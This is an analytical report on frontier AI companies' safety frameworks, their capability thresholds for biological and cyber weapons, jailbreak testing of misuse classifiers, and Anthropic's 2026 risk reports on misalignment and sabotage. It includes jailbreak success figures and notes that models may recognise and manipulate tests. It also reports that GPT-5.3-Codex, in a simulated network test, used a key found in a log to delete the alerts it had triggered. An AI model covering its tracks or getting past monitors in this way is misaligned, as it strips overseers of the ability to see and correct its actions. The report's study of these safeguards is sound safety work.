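Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome and works back to what a model would have to contribute to it. Its first framework, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. One outcome was the spread of known, medium-impact biological weapons to people with low or moderate skills. For each outcome, Meta described threat scenarios and asked how much a model would help someone carry them out.

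It then placed the model at one of three levels. A Moderate model gave no significant help with any scenario, and Meta could release it. A High model helped significantly with a scenario but did not make it possible. Meta would restrict such a model to a core research team until safeguards reduced the risk to Moderate.

A model was Critical if it would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario that could lead to a catastrophe and if Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta would then stop development and limit access to a small number of experts. OpenAI also halts development at its Critical level, but Meta's condition was harder to meet because it required both that the model enable something other tools did not and that Meta had no adequate safeguard.

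The second part of Meta's stop condition should be easier to meet for a company that publishes its weights, because filters and account bans do not protect a model that anyone can download. A company that keeps the same model on its own servers could argue that its safeguards work, and so continue development. Whether Meta must stop therefore depends partly on how it intends to release the model.

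In April 2026, Meta replaced this framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which adds loss of control to the two original areas and again identifies specific catastrophic risks in each. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the new framework together with a safety report on the model Muse Spark, and called the framework significantly updated and more rigorous.

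### xAI's numerical limits

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, chose limits on how a model behaves in tests. xAI (2025) published them in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 20, 2025, which dealt with malicious use and loss of control. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, another LessWrong post, quoted the two conditions for deployment:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for dangerous help.
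- It must be dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that puts a model under pressure to contradict what it says in neutral conditions.

These are unusually clear, and anyone with the same test questions could check them. They are also lenient. A model that lied in 49 of 100 MASK tests would pass. For restricted queries, suppose that an attacker asks for the same thing in 20 different ways and that each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success. The chance of at least one answer is

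1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent.

Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that blocks one version of a question may block most of the others. But an attacker who finds one reliable way around the filter can reuse it, so the average answer rate is a poor measure of the danger.

The post called the thresholds nearly meaningless and said that meeting them was little evidence of safety. It also questioned whether xAI had kept to them. xAI had argued that MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1 raised no serious concern because the model was for programming and unlikely to become a general assistant. The post pointed out that the MASK limit had no exception for a model's intended use, and that xAI had not disclosed whether the model met the limit on restricted queries.

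An advantage of publishing a number is that outsiders could see that xAI's explanation did not match its rule. Such a contradiction is harder to spot when a company promises only "acceptable" risk. The MASK limit is still a strange measure of loss of control, because an agent that writes and runs software by itself has more opportunity to do damage than a chatbot, and honesty in conversation covers only a small part of what could go wrong.

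xAI again set quantitative thresholds in December 2025, in an edition written to comply with Californian law. Its June 2026 framework follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and leaves room for the company to add new areas of risk as they become significant.

### The four frameworks compared

Several other companies use variations on these designs. Microsoft, for instance, first identifies models that are highly capable in general and handles other models under its ordinary AI governance programme. The table gives OpenAI's and Google's rules in force in autumn 2026, and Meta's and xAI's 2025 rules described above.

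| Company | Threshold | Condition for release | Condition for internal use | Rule on competitors | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: significantly increases an existing danger. Critical: creates a new kind of danger | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | High for cyberattack: misalignment safeguards in large-scale use. Critical: safeguards during development | May relax safeguards under four conditions | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse the decision |
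| Google | Critical levels for severe harm; tracked levels for significant harm | Acceptable residual risk, with a safety case at critical levels | The same for high-risk use, at AI research and misalignment thresholds | Considers rivals' models when it assesses residual risk | An unnamed governance function |
| Meta (2025) | How far the model enables a catastrophic scenario | Risk no higher than Moderate | High: core research team only. Critical: a few experts, and development stops | No separate rule, but "uniquely enable" depends on what else is available | Company leaders |
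| xAI (August 2025) | Limits on test behaviour | Under 1 in 20 restricted queries answered; under 1 in 2 MASK tests dishonest | No separate numerical limit | None in the numerical limits | The company itself |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that the leading companies' frameworks had "weak teeth", partly because some lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to decide. xAI's limits suggest that numbers alone would not fix this, since a company can choose numbers that are easy to meet.

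### One biological capability under each framework

The thresholds differ more in use than a table of them suggests. In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a new model helps people with a biology degree make a known pathogen that would kill about 200 people in an attack. In trials with a harmless substitute, 2 percent of volunteers succeed with tools from 2021, 8 percent with a competitor's public model, and 10 percent with the new model. The new model's safeguards let through 3 percent of restricted queries.

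*OpenAI* would probably rate the model High. The volunteers have basic training, the threat is known, and the model raises their success rate from 2 to 10 percent. The competitor's model does not affect the rating because OpenAI compares the new model with tools from 2021. The company could continue training, but it would need security controls and, before release, safeguards against misuse.

*Google* would find the same gain of 8 percentage points if its baseline without generative AI was also 2 percent. It would then have to judge whether the additional harm was severe or only significant. Its critical level refers to expected harm, which depends on how many people try. With ten attempts a year, the model would cause an average of 160 extra deaths a year (10 × 0.08 × 200). With one attempt every ten years, the average would be 1.6 a year. The model might therefore reach the critical level,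 which requires a safety case, or only the tracked level, which does not.

*Meta*, under its 2025 rules, would have had good grounds for not rating the new model Critical, because someone could already carry out the attack with the competitor's model and the new one would not uniquely enable it. If Meta measured the new model's help against the competitor's model, the gain would be only 2 points, and Meta might have rated the new model Moderate and released it. If Meta measured it against older tools, the gain would be 8 points, and a High rating would have kept the model inside the company until Meta had reduced the risk.

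*xAI's* limit on restricted queries would allow the release, because the model answered 3 percent of them and the limit is 5 percent. The limit measures how often the model answers, not how useful the answers are, so it would allow the release even if the model raised the volunteers' success rate to 90 percent. A much weaker model that answered 6 percent of the queries would exceed the limit.

If the model helped an expert create a new pathogen that could kill millions, OpenAI would rate it Critical and halt development until it had specified the necessary safeguards. Google has dropped the separate threshold for experts that it had in 2024. Its single critical level for such weapons covers people with low to medium resources, so it might apply to an expert in a modest laboratory but not to one with a large budget. Even if the model reached that level, Google could continue training it without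 any deployment safeguards, provided it considered the weights secure enough.

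## The first thresholds treated as crossed, May 2025 to February 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had not required for any earlier model. OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology in July 2025 and its High safeguards for cyberattacks in February 2026. In each case, the company could not rule out that its model had crossed the threshold, but it did not conclude that it had.

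### The biology tests on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic began preparing before it had any results for the new model. It had found the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, far enough below the biology threshold, but improving on tasks used as stand-ins for weapons work. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next top model whether or not tests showed they were necessary, because it wanted to have the safeguards ready early and learn from running them.

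In its system card for Claude 4, a report on tests of the new models, Anthropic distinguished two kinds of test. A rule-out test shows that a model is below a threshold if it does badly. A rule-in test shows that a model has crossed it, so it needs a higher pass mark and usually human volunteers. Most of the tests were of the first kind, and Claude Opus 4's results were mixed:

| Test | Bar Anthropic set | Claude Opus 4 |
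|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with volunteers | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50 percent rules the threshold out; above 80 percent rules it in | 83 and 72 percent |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on more than 80 percent | Beat them on 17, or 52 percent |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1 percent | Above it, as the previous model already was |
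| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | A complete, workable design for at least one pathogen | None |

Experts from the consulting firm Deloitte also questioned the model over three days. They found substantially more risk in some steps toward obtaining a weapon, but the model still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

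#### The planning trial

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Anthropic used the internet as the baseline because it is the easiest alternative for someone without a model. Deloitte graded the plans on how well they covered the key steps.

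The average score was 25 percent for the control group, 42 percent for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a smaller model released at the same time), and 63 percent for the group with Claude Opus 4. Every participant made at least one critical mistake.

Claude Opus 4's result was 2.53 times the control score, below the maximum of 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company judged it too close to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. This was sensible with such small groups. Anthropic gave margins of 13 points on both scores, and taking opposite ends of those margins gives ratios from 1.3 to 6.3. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range includes both of Anthropic's cutoffs.

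No model could have reached the upper bar, a ratio of 5, in this trial. The control group averaged 25 percent, so even perfect plans from everyone else would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative bar, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, was also impossible to meet if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points.

Claude Sonnet 4 also scored between the two bars on the virology tasks, at 55 and 64 percent, but Anthropic concluded that it was below the threshold and released it under ASL-2. The company therefore weighed the results together instead of treating any middle-range result as creating enough doubt to require ASL-3.

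Anthropic presented its decision to protect Claude Opus 4 beyond ASL-2 as one its policy allowed, since it could always apply stronger protections than it was sure a model needed. But its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the 2024 rule on the burden of proof, so releasing the model under ASL-2 would have broken the policy because the tests were inconclusive.

### The ASL-3 safeguards against misuse

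Anthropic tightened security for the model weights and switched on classifiers that block a narrow range of dangerous material in real time, initially only material related to biological weapons. Slower classifiers searched past conversations for anything the real-time ones had missed. Anthropic also paid outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks and hired firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. It exempted some vetted customers from the blocking.

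Anthropic's policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse but set no numerical threshold. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company interpreted this as requiring significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that stricter readings were possible. It assumed that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it focused on universal jailbreaks that keep the answers accurate.

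The best evidence came from a public contest in which people tried to get past an earlier version of the classifiers on eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and they needed 50 hours on average. However, the classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to defeat.

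Anthropic expected an effective public jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Over a 60-day project, that could still give an attacker 6 to 12 days of access. Anthropic thought this access was less dangerous than it seems because most jailbreaks made the model's answers worse. It could also retrain its classifiers quickly. In one test, training on variations of known attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 percent to 0.53 percent.

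### ChatGPT agent and High capability in biology

OpenAI's first High designation, in July 2025, was for ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web, runs programs and carries out tasks for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But earlier models had already been close to High, and the new system was somewhat better. OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could take a model over the threshold even if none looked important alone.

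Few of the automated scores clearly indicated that ChatGPT agent had crossed the threshold. It did no better than earlier models on virology questions with images. It had the best score on finding errors in laboratory procedures but still scored below the median expert. It improved most clearly on questions that required searching the scientific literature extensively. The biosecurity group SecureBio chose ten of these questions that OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

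Seven outside experts then each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, especially for graduate students with laboratory experience, though an undergraduate would still need practical skills. The model gave some wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to avoid detailed instructions on research that could serve either medicine or an attack. It also ran two monitors on all the system's traffic. A fast classifier flagged conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model checked whether each answer was safe to show. Human reviewers could ban users, and in extreme cases OpenAI might notify the police.

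On the hardest prompts from expert testers, the trained model alone gave an unsafe answer 12.1 percent of the time. The reasoning monitor missed 16.2 percent of the dangerous material in a separate hard test. If these failures were independent, about 2 percent of such attempts would get past both. The real figure could be higher, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the monitor. It could also be lower, because OpenAI chose unusually difficult cases for both tests.

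*Risky Business*, from NTI, a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying the system as High without waiting for definitive evidence. OpenAI then gave the main reasoning model in GPT-5 the same classification. By February 2026 it was routinely treating new models in the series as High in biology.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and High capability in cyberattack

In November 2025, OpenAI predicted that its models would soon cross the High threshold for cyberattack. It first applied that threshold's safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released on February 5, 2026.

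OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested the first skill with professional hacking puzzles and the second with attacks on simulated company networks. To test consistency, it asked the model to break into web applications with known weaknesses, without telling the model what they were.

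GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios at least once in 16 tries, while its predecessor completed eight. In one scenario, the model set off too many alarms, found a key in a log file that the testers had overlooked, and used it to delete the alerts.

OpenAI considered a pass on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the web applications were easier targets than an operating system. OpenAI therefore knew only that the model passed the tests that had kept earlier models below the threshold. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, although the company said in its announcement that it did not have definitive evidence of this.

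The security company Irregular, which tested the model for OpenAI, found less improvement. The model solved 72 percent of Irregular's challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 75 and 80 percent for two earlier models that OpenAI had not rated High. It completed none of the company's longer scenarios, which require planning over several stages. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* called the High rating "a conservative deployment posture".

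#### How the cyber safeguards held up

Attackers and security testers ask models for many of the same things. OpenAI therefore gave logged-in users the advanced abilities by default, and required those who often did high-risk work to verify their identity. A two-stage monitor like the one for biology checked the traffic. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company sent high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2 and expected this to affect a very small share of traffic.

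Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks of the monitor and found six complete and fourteen partial ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per prohibited request, its jailbreak worked on 77.8 percent of the requests.

OpenAI did not consider the testers' jailbreaks a reason to delay the release. It judged the remaining risk acceptable mainly because new jailbreaks would be hard to find, its account monitoring could still catch people who used one, and it could fix those that became public. The institute's result weakens the claim that jailbreaks would be hard to find. The argument about monitoring is stronger, because someone who sends the same prohibited request 200 times is easy to notice. But OpenAI acknowledged that false alarms could delay the detection of real attackers and that banned users might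 return under new identities.

With the release, OpenAI also said that its framework's rule on large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability was ambiguous. It said it had meant the rule to require safeguards against misalignment only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but it had no robust test for that ability. OpenAI's internal monitoring consisted of reviewing the model's actions afterwards, which it did not consider adequate for a formal case that internal use was safe. OpenAI's reading of the rule later became the subject of a legal complaint.

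### Google's early warnings

Google DeepMind set alert thresholds below its critical levels. In the first half of 2025, it reported in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. It thought a revised model might reach that level in the next few months, and said it had sped up its work on safeguards and was putting a response plan in place.

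That August, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer on each problem. It reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google said it needed more research to determine whether the model had reached the critical level and added safeguards as a precaution, in effect making the same decision as Anthropic and OpenAI. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, again passed the alert threshold for cyberattack, and Google again concluded that the model was below the critical level.

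Google's alerts gave outsiders some notice that a model was near a threshold, which a single threshold cannot do. But an alert is useful mainly if the company then determines whether the model has crossed the main threshold. Google had not determined this for Deep Think when it released the model, so the alert itself triggered the safeguards.

### The gpt-oss models and further training

OpenAI faced a different problem with gpt-oss, two models whose weights it published on August 5, 2025. It could not recall the files, and anyone could train the models to stop refusing requests and teach them new skills. OpenAI would therefore have missed the main danger by testing only the released versions.

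*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to build the most dangerous version of the company's open-weight models themselves, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and used reinforcement learning to train the larger model on them, with access to a web browser. For cyberattack, they trained it to solve hacking puzzles in an environment where it could write and run code.

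Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. In biology it was slightly ahead of other companies' open models, but several came close to matching it without any special training. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss still did not reach High, and the results contributed to the decision to release it.

This was a demanding test by the standards of 2025, when few attackers could train a model as well as OpenAI. It is weaker evidence about later years, because people may find better training methods or connect the same weights to better tools. A company that cannot recall a model therefore needs a wider safety margin than one that can. The margin for gpt-oss is hard to judge, because three weeks before publishing it, OpenAI had described its earlier models as on the cusp of High in biology. Scoring below o3 did not necessarily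 put gpt-oss far from the threshold.

The comparison with other open models is an argument from marginal risk. It is more convincing for open weights than for a hosted service, because a rival's published model will also remain available. However, a series of such releases can still add up to a large increase in risk.

### The cost of misuse classifiers

Precautionary safeguards are easier to justify if they add few refusals and little computing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) gave the first published figures for Anthropic's method. The classifiers increased refusals on the company's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it described the additional computing only as "moderate".

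A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) described a system that wrongly refused far fewer requests and needed much less additional computing. The system first runs a check on the model's internal activity, which takes very little computing, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier that evaluates the request and answer together. It refused 0.05 percent of real traffic, and Anthropic estimated the additional computing at about 1 percent. For a hypothetical service with 10 million harmless requests a day, this would reduce wrongful refusals from about 38,000 a day to about 5,000.

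These averages are low partly because most people never ask about dangerous biology. People who work near the subject are wrongly blocked much more often. When Anthropic retrained a classifier to stop new jailbreaks, the rate of wrongful blocking on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. The company thought it could lower the rate by adding more harmless biology to the training data.

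A larger share of the OpenAI reasoning monitor's flags were false alarms for cyberattack than for biology. In OpenAI's hard test for biology, 64.7 percent of what the monitor flagged was actually dangerous or high-risk. In the equivalent test for cyberattack, the figure was 37.1 percent for users' requests and 24.1 percent for the model's answers. The tests contained many borderline cases, and the figures do not measure how often ordinary programmers had trouble, but they suggest that attackers and defenders are harder to tell apart in computer security than in biology. In September 2026, as it prepared to release its first model rated Critical for cyberattack, OpenAI warned that its stricter checks might also interrupt work unrelated to security.

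### Acting without proof

Activating the safeguards as a precaution made sense for these models. The burden of the safeguards was manageable, and the studies that might have settled whether a model had crossed the threshold took longer than the interval between models. If Anthropic had waited for a conclusive result, Claude Opus 4 would have had weaker protection in the meantime.

The companies did not establish what would count as a conclusive result, especially in biology. A test can help rule out a dangerous capability only while models fail it, and Epoch AI, a research group, found that models scored nearly perfectly on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology.

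A company then needs evidence from people using the model, and there was very little. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and found that only Anthropic had reported a human uplift trial. The trial measured written plans, which Anthropic considered a much weaker guide to real attacks than work that also involves materials, persistence and practical skill. No model could have reached the trial's ratio for a significant added risk.

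Cyberattack thresholds are easier to assess than biological weapons thresholds because testers can let a model carry out a real attack on their own machines. When OpenAI declared in September 2026 that a model had reached the Critical level, it cited working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system that used previously unknown flaws. Researchers can't responsibly run the equivalent test for biological weapons, so they have to use harmless substitutes and argue about how closely these resemble the real task.

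The lack of a clear test also makes it hard to remove safeguards. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might return Claude Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further study showed that the model was below the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic was still using ASL-3 and had not settled the question, and if it never can, the safeguards it described as provisional will stay in place.

Treating a threshold as crossed because it can't be ruled out is tolerable when the result is a classifier that wrongly refuses one request in 2,000. It would be much harder to accept if the company had to halt development or spend years on security. The company would then have a strong commercial reason to find that it could rule the threshold out, or to change the rule. It could make both harder to do by publishing, before it tests a model, a result that would count as crossing the threshold, and by checking that the test can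 produce that result.

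## Anthropic's 2026 move from fixed conditions to published risk arguments

Anthropic was able to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, but those for higher levels would have been far more demanding, and the company rewrote its policy before it reached them. In 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped that commitment. The company now promises to keep a minimum set of safeguards whatever its rivals do, sets public goals for stronger ones, and regularly publishes its reasons for continuing to train and deploy models.

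### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic thought the old policy had partly worked. Having to meet the ASL-3 standard had pushed its staff to build better misuse classifiers, and some other companies had built similar ones. But Anthropic doubted that it could meet the higher standards alone, and gave the example of SL5, which RAND had judged impossible in 2024. It had once hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time models became that dangerous, but in 2026 it saw little sign of this. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

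Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that its models had crossed a capability threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Reducing these consequences makes an honest declaration more likely, but it also means that a declaration leads to less action.

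Anthropic's old policy required an "affirmative case", a written argument that the company had dealt with the most pressing risks from misalignment, for any model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but said that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for its strongest new models. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic dropped both the entry-level threshold and the affirmative case.

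### What Anthropic dropped and kept

In its largest change, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if the required safeguards were not ready in time. From 2024 on, the footnote about rivals with weaker safeguards had allowed an exception to that promise. Williams and Freund describe the old policy as starting from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could weaken because of its rivals. They describe the new one as starting from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic must strengthen only if its rivals strengthen theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

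This matters in practice even if both versions would lead to the same safeguards. Previously, Anthropic could use the footnote only if it also warned of the danger and lobbied the government. Under the new default, it can go without the stronger safeguards without invoking an exception, but it has to discuss the gap in its published reports.

The company also stopped describing safeguards for levels beyond the next one because it had found lists of future controls "overly rigid". It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds and deleted a note that it was assessing cyber operations. It gave no reason for either change, and Williams and Freund suggest that it may think these dangers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk supports that reading, because its examples are threats to human existence and the fundamental destabilisation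 of global systems, a much higher bar than OpenAI's.

Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard it was already using, and ASL-3 remains its name for the protections on its current models.

### Three thresholds, each with a plan and a recommendation

Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on December 2, still listed version 3.4 as current, so the conditions had not changed.

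The policy's split between company plans and industry recommendations covers misuse and misalignment as well as security:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| *Known weapons:* the model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections, including classifiers, exemptions for trusted users and rewards for finding jailbreaks | A strong argument that neither the product nor stolen weights make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
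| *New weapons:* the model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses; identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting them early | The same kind of argument, but covering attackers with ample money and staff |
| *Misaligned systems:* people rely heavily on a model that has extensive access and some ability to act alone and deceive | Publish the model's abilities and tendencies, the company's monitoring practices and the level of risk | A strong argument that the model will not commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe |

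Another threshold covers the automation of research. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold based on expected future models.

For known weapons, Anthropic's plan is close to its recommendation, which it expects to meet continuously but does not guarantee because attackers adapt. For new weapons, it promises to extend existing protections but does not promise that they will be strong enough to stop the attackers it has in mind. For misaligned systems, the plan consists of disclosure, so Anthropic could carry it out in full while reporting high risk.

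#### A changed definition of new weapons

Anthropic has changed its threshold for new weapons since February. In version 3.0, a model reached it by significantly helping a group such as an expert-backed team with moderate resources, if the resulting weapon could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, in May, a model reaches it only by substituting for one of a few hundred leading specialists through the whole process, from designing the agent to spreading it. Anthropic assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from top programmes, and compares the model with the best AI available in 2023. The potential damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19.

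The new definition is stricter than the February one in one way and looser in another. A model that let a team without a leading specialist make a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 would meet the new threshold but not the February one. The reverse would be true of a model that greatly sped up work on a far worse weapon if the team still had to recruit the specialist.

#### Risk that depends on use

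Whether a model reaches the misalignment threshold depends on how people use it as well as what it can do, so Anthropic could in principle bring a model back below the threshold by cutting its access to sensitive systems, without making it less capable. The company expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

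Anthropic thinks a developer might at first satisfy the recommendation with a fairly simple case that the model lacks the skill to do lasting damage unnoticed. As models improve, the developer would need to support its case in other ways, such as dividing up access, reviewing code, monitoring the model and showing that it does not tend to deceive. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may increasingly be able to detect tests and manipulate them, which would weaken evidence that a model does not tend to deceive.

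### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic has moved most of its plans for stronger safeguards into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company calls the goals ambitious but achievable, and says they are not hard commitments. The roadmap is meant to keep some of the pressure that the old requirements put on staff. Safety work often needs several teams to give up time they would rather spend on products, and a published deadline gives managers a reason to insist on the work. Anthropic can change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken them simply because it can't meet them.

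The results so far are respectable. By April 2, Anthropic had launched the unconventional security research projects it had promised and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of past goals, includes a harder goal from February, which was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers by January 2027. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. The company was only moderately confident that it would succeed. It built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, and declared the goal complete on October 6.

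This goal had a deadline and a comparison with outsiders, so it is more informative than a promise to "improve testing". But Anthropic chose the comparison, carried it out and judged the result. A company can also meet such a goal while the danger grows. For example, outperforming the bug bounty participants of 2026 at finding jailbreaks does not show that the classifiers would withstand attacks by a state.

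On October 19, Anthropic also added to the Roadmap a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company reasoned that rules against deploying dangerous models might not be enough without measures on the speed of research.

### Risk Reports

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and on any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. The internal models covered include, at a minimum, any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Each report describes the company's models and practices as of a date no more than 30 days before publication.

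If Anthropic releases a model between reports that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis. For an internal model with significantly greater risks, it must publish within 30 days of determining that the risks are greater, so a slow assessment also delays publication.

The reports partly replace the old lists of required safeguards. Anthropic describes its safeguards and must then either keep to that description or record any departures. Readers can compare one report with the next, but they can't use the policy to predict which safeguards a more capable model will have.

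#### How a report makes its argument

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case on misaligned models in eight numbered claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly. Another is that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without the company noticing is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

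The overall case therefore depends heavily on the judgement that no such misalignment exists. Anthropic supports this judgement with experience from earlier models, an analysis of how it trained the current ones and the results of its alignment tests. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence from those tests. Campos's 2023 complaint about the word "unlikely" also applies to these phrases. But readers can now identify the step they doubt, and outsiders can examine one section closely, as METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) did.

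#### Weighing risks against benefits

In each report, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. Under the old policy, it considered only whether those risks were acceptable. Now the company can continue despite a substantial risk if it believes the benefits are larger, and it estimates both itself. It hasn't said how much medical progress, for example, would justify a given chance of catastrophe. Most of the benefits are also easier to observe than a rare disaster, which could bias the comparison toward going ahead.

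As a partial check, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to what rivals' models already pose. If it decides that the whole industry is imposing a high risk and uses its rivals to help justify continuing, it must also publish:

- what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with theirs
- how much this comparison influenced its assessment
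- what it expects to gain by keeping its models or advancing further
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

#### Who approves a report

Staff with relevant expertise draft the report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to proceed, both bodies must approve the report. This requirement is useful because it stops two executives from judging the most tempting argument for release alone. But Anthropic does not define a major role, so executives who thought their case was strong enough without the marginal risk argument could avoid seeking approval.

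Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model over the research-automation threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers, which gives a body outside management some control. But since a change in July, fewer employees can notice whether the public version leaves out something important. Anthropic used to share the full report with all staff who had ordinary clearance. It now has to share it with only 200 employees, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited highly sensitive material and the company's growth as reasons for the change.

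### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Anthropic kept some commitments to delay, but they depend on what its competitors are doing. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those over the research-automation threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one, it will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This obligation ends if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
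- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make this argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good overall.

More broadly, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match any significantly better safeguard that a competitor adopts, if Anthropic can do so at similar or lower cost, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

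Neither commitment to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic has no clear lead in such a race, and the careless competitor's poor safeguards mean that not every rival can make the required argument. Anthropic can still choose to delay, but it has not committed to doing so.

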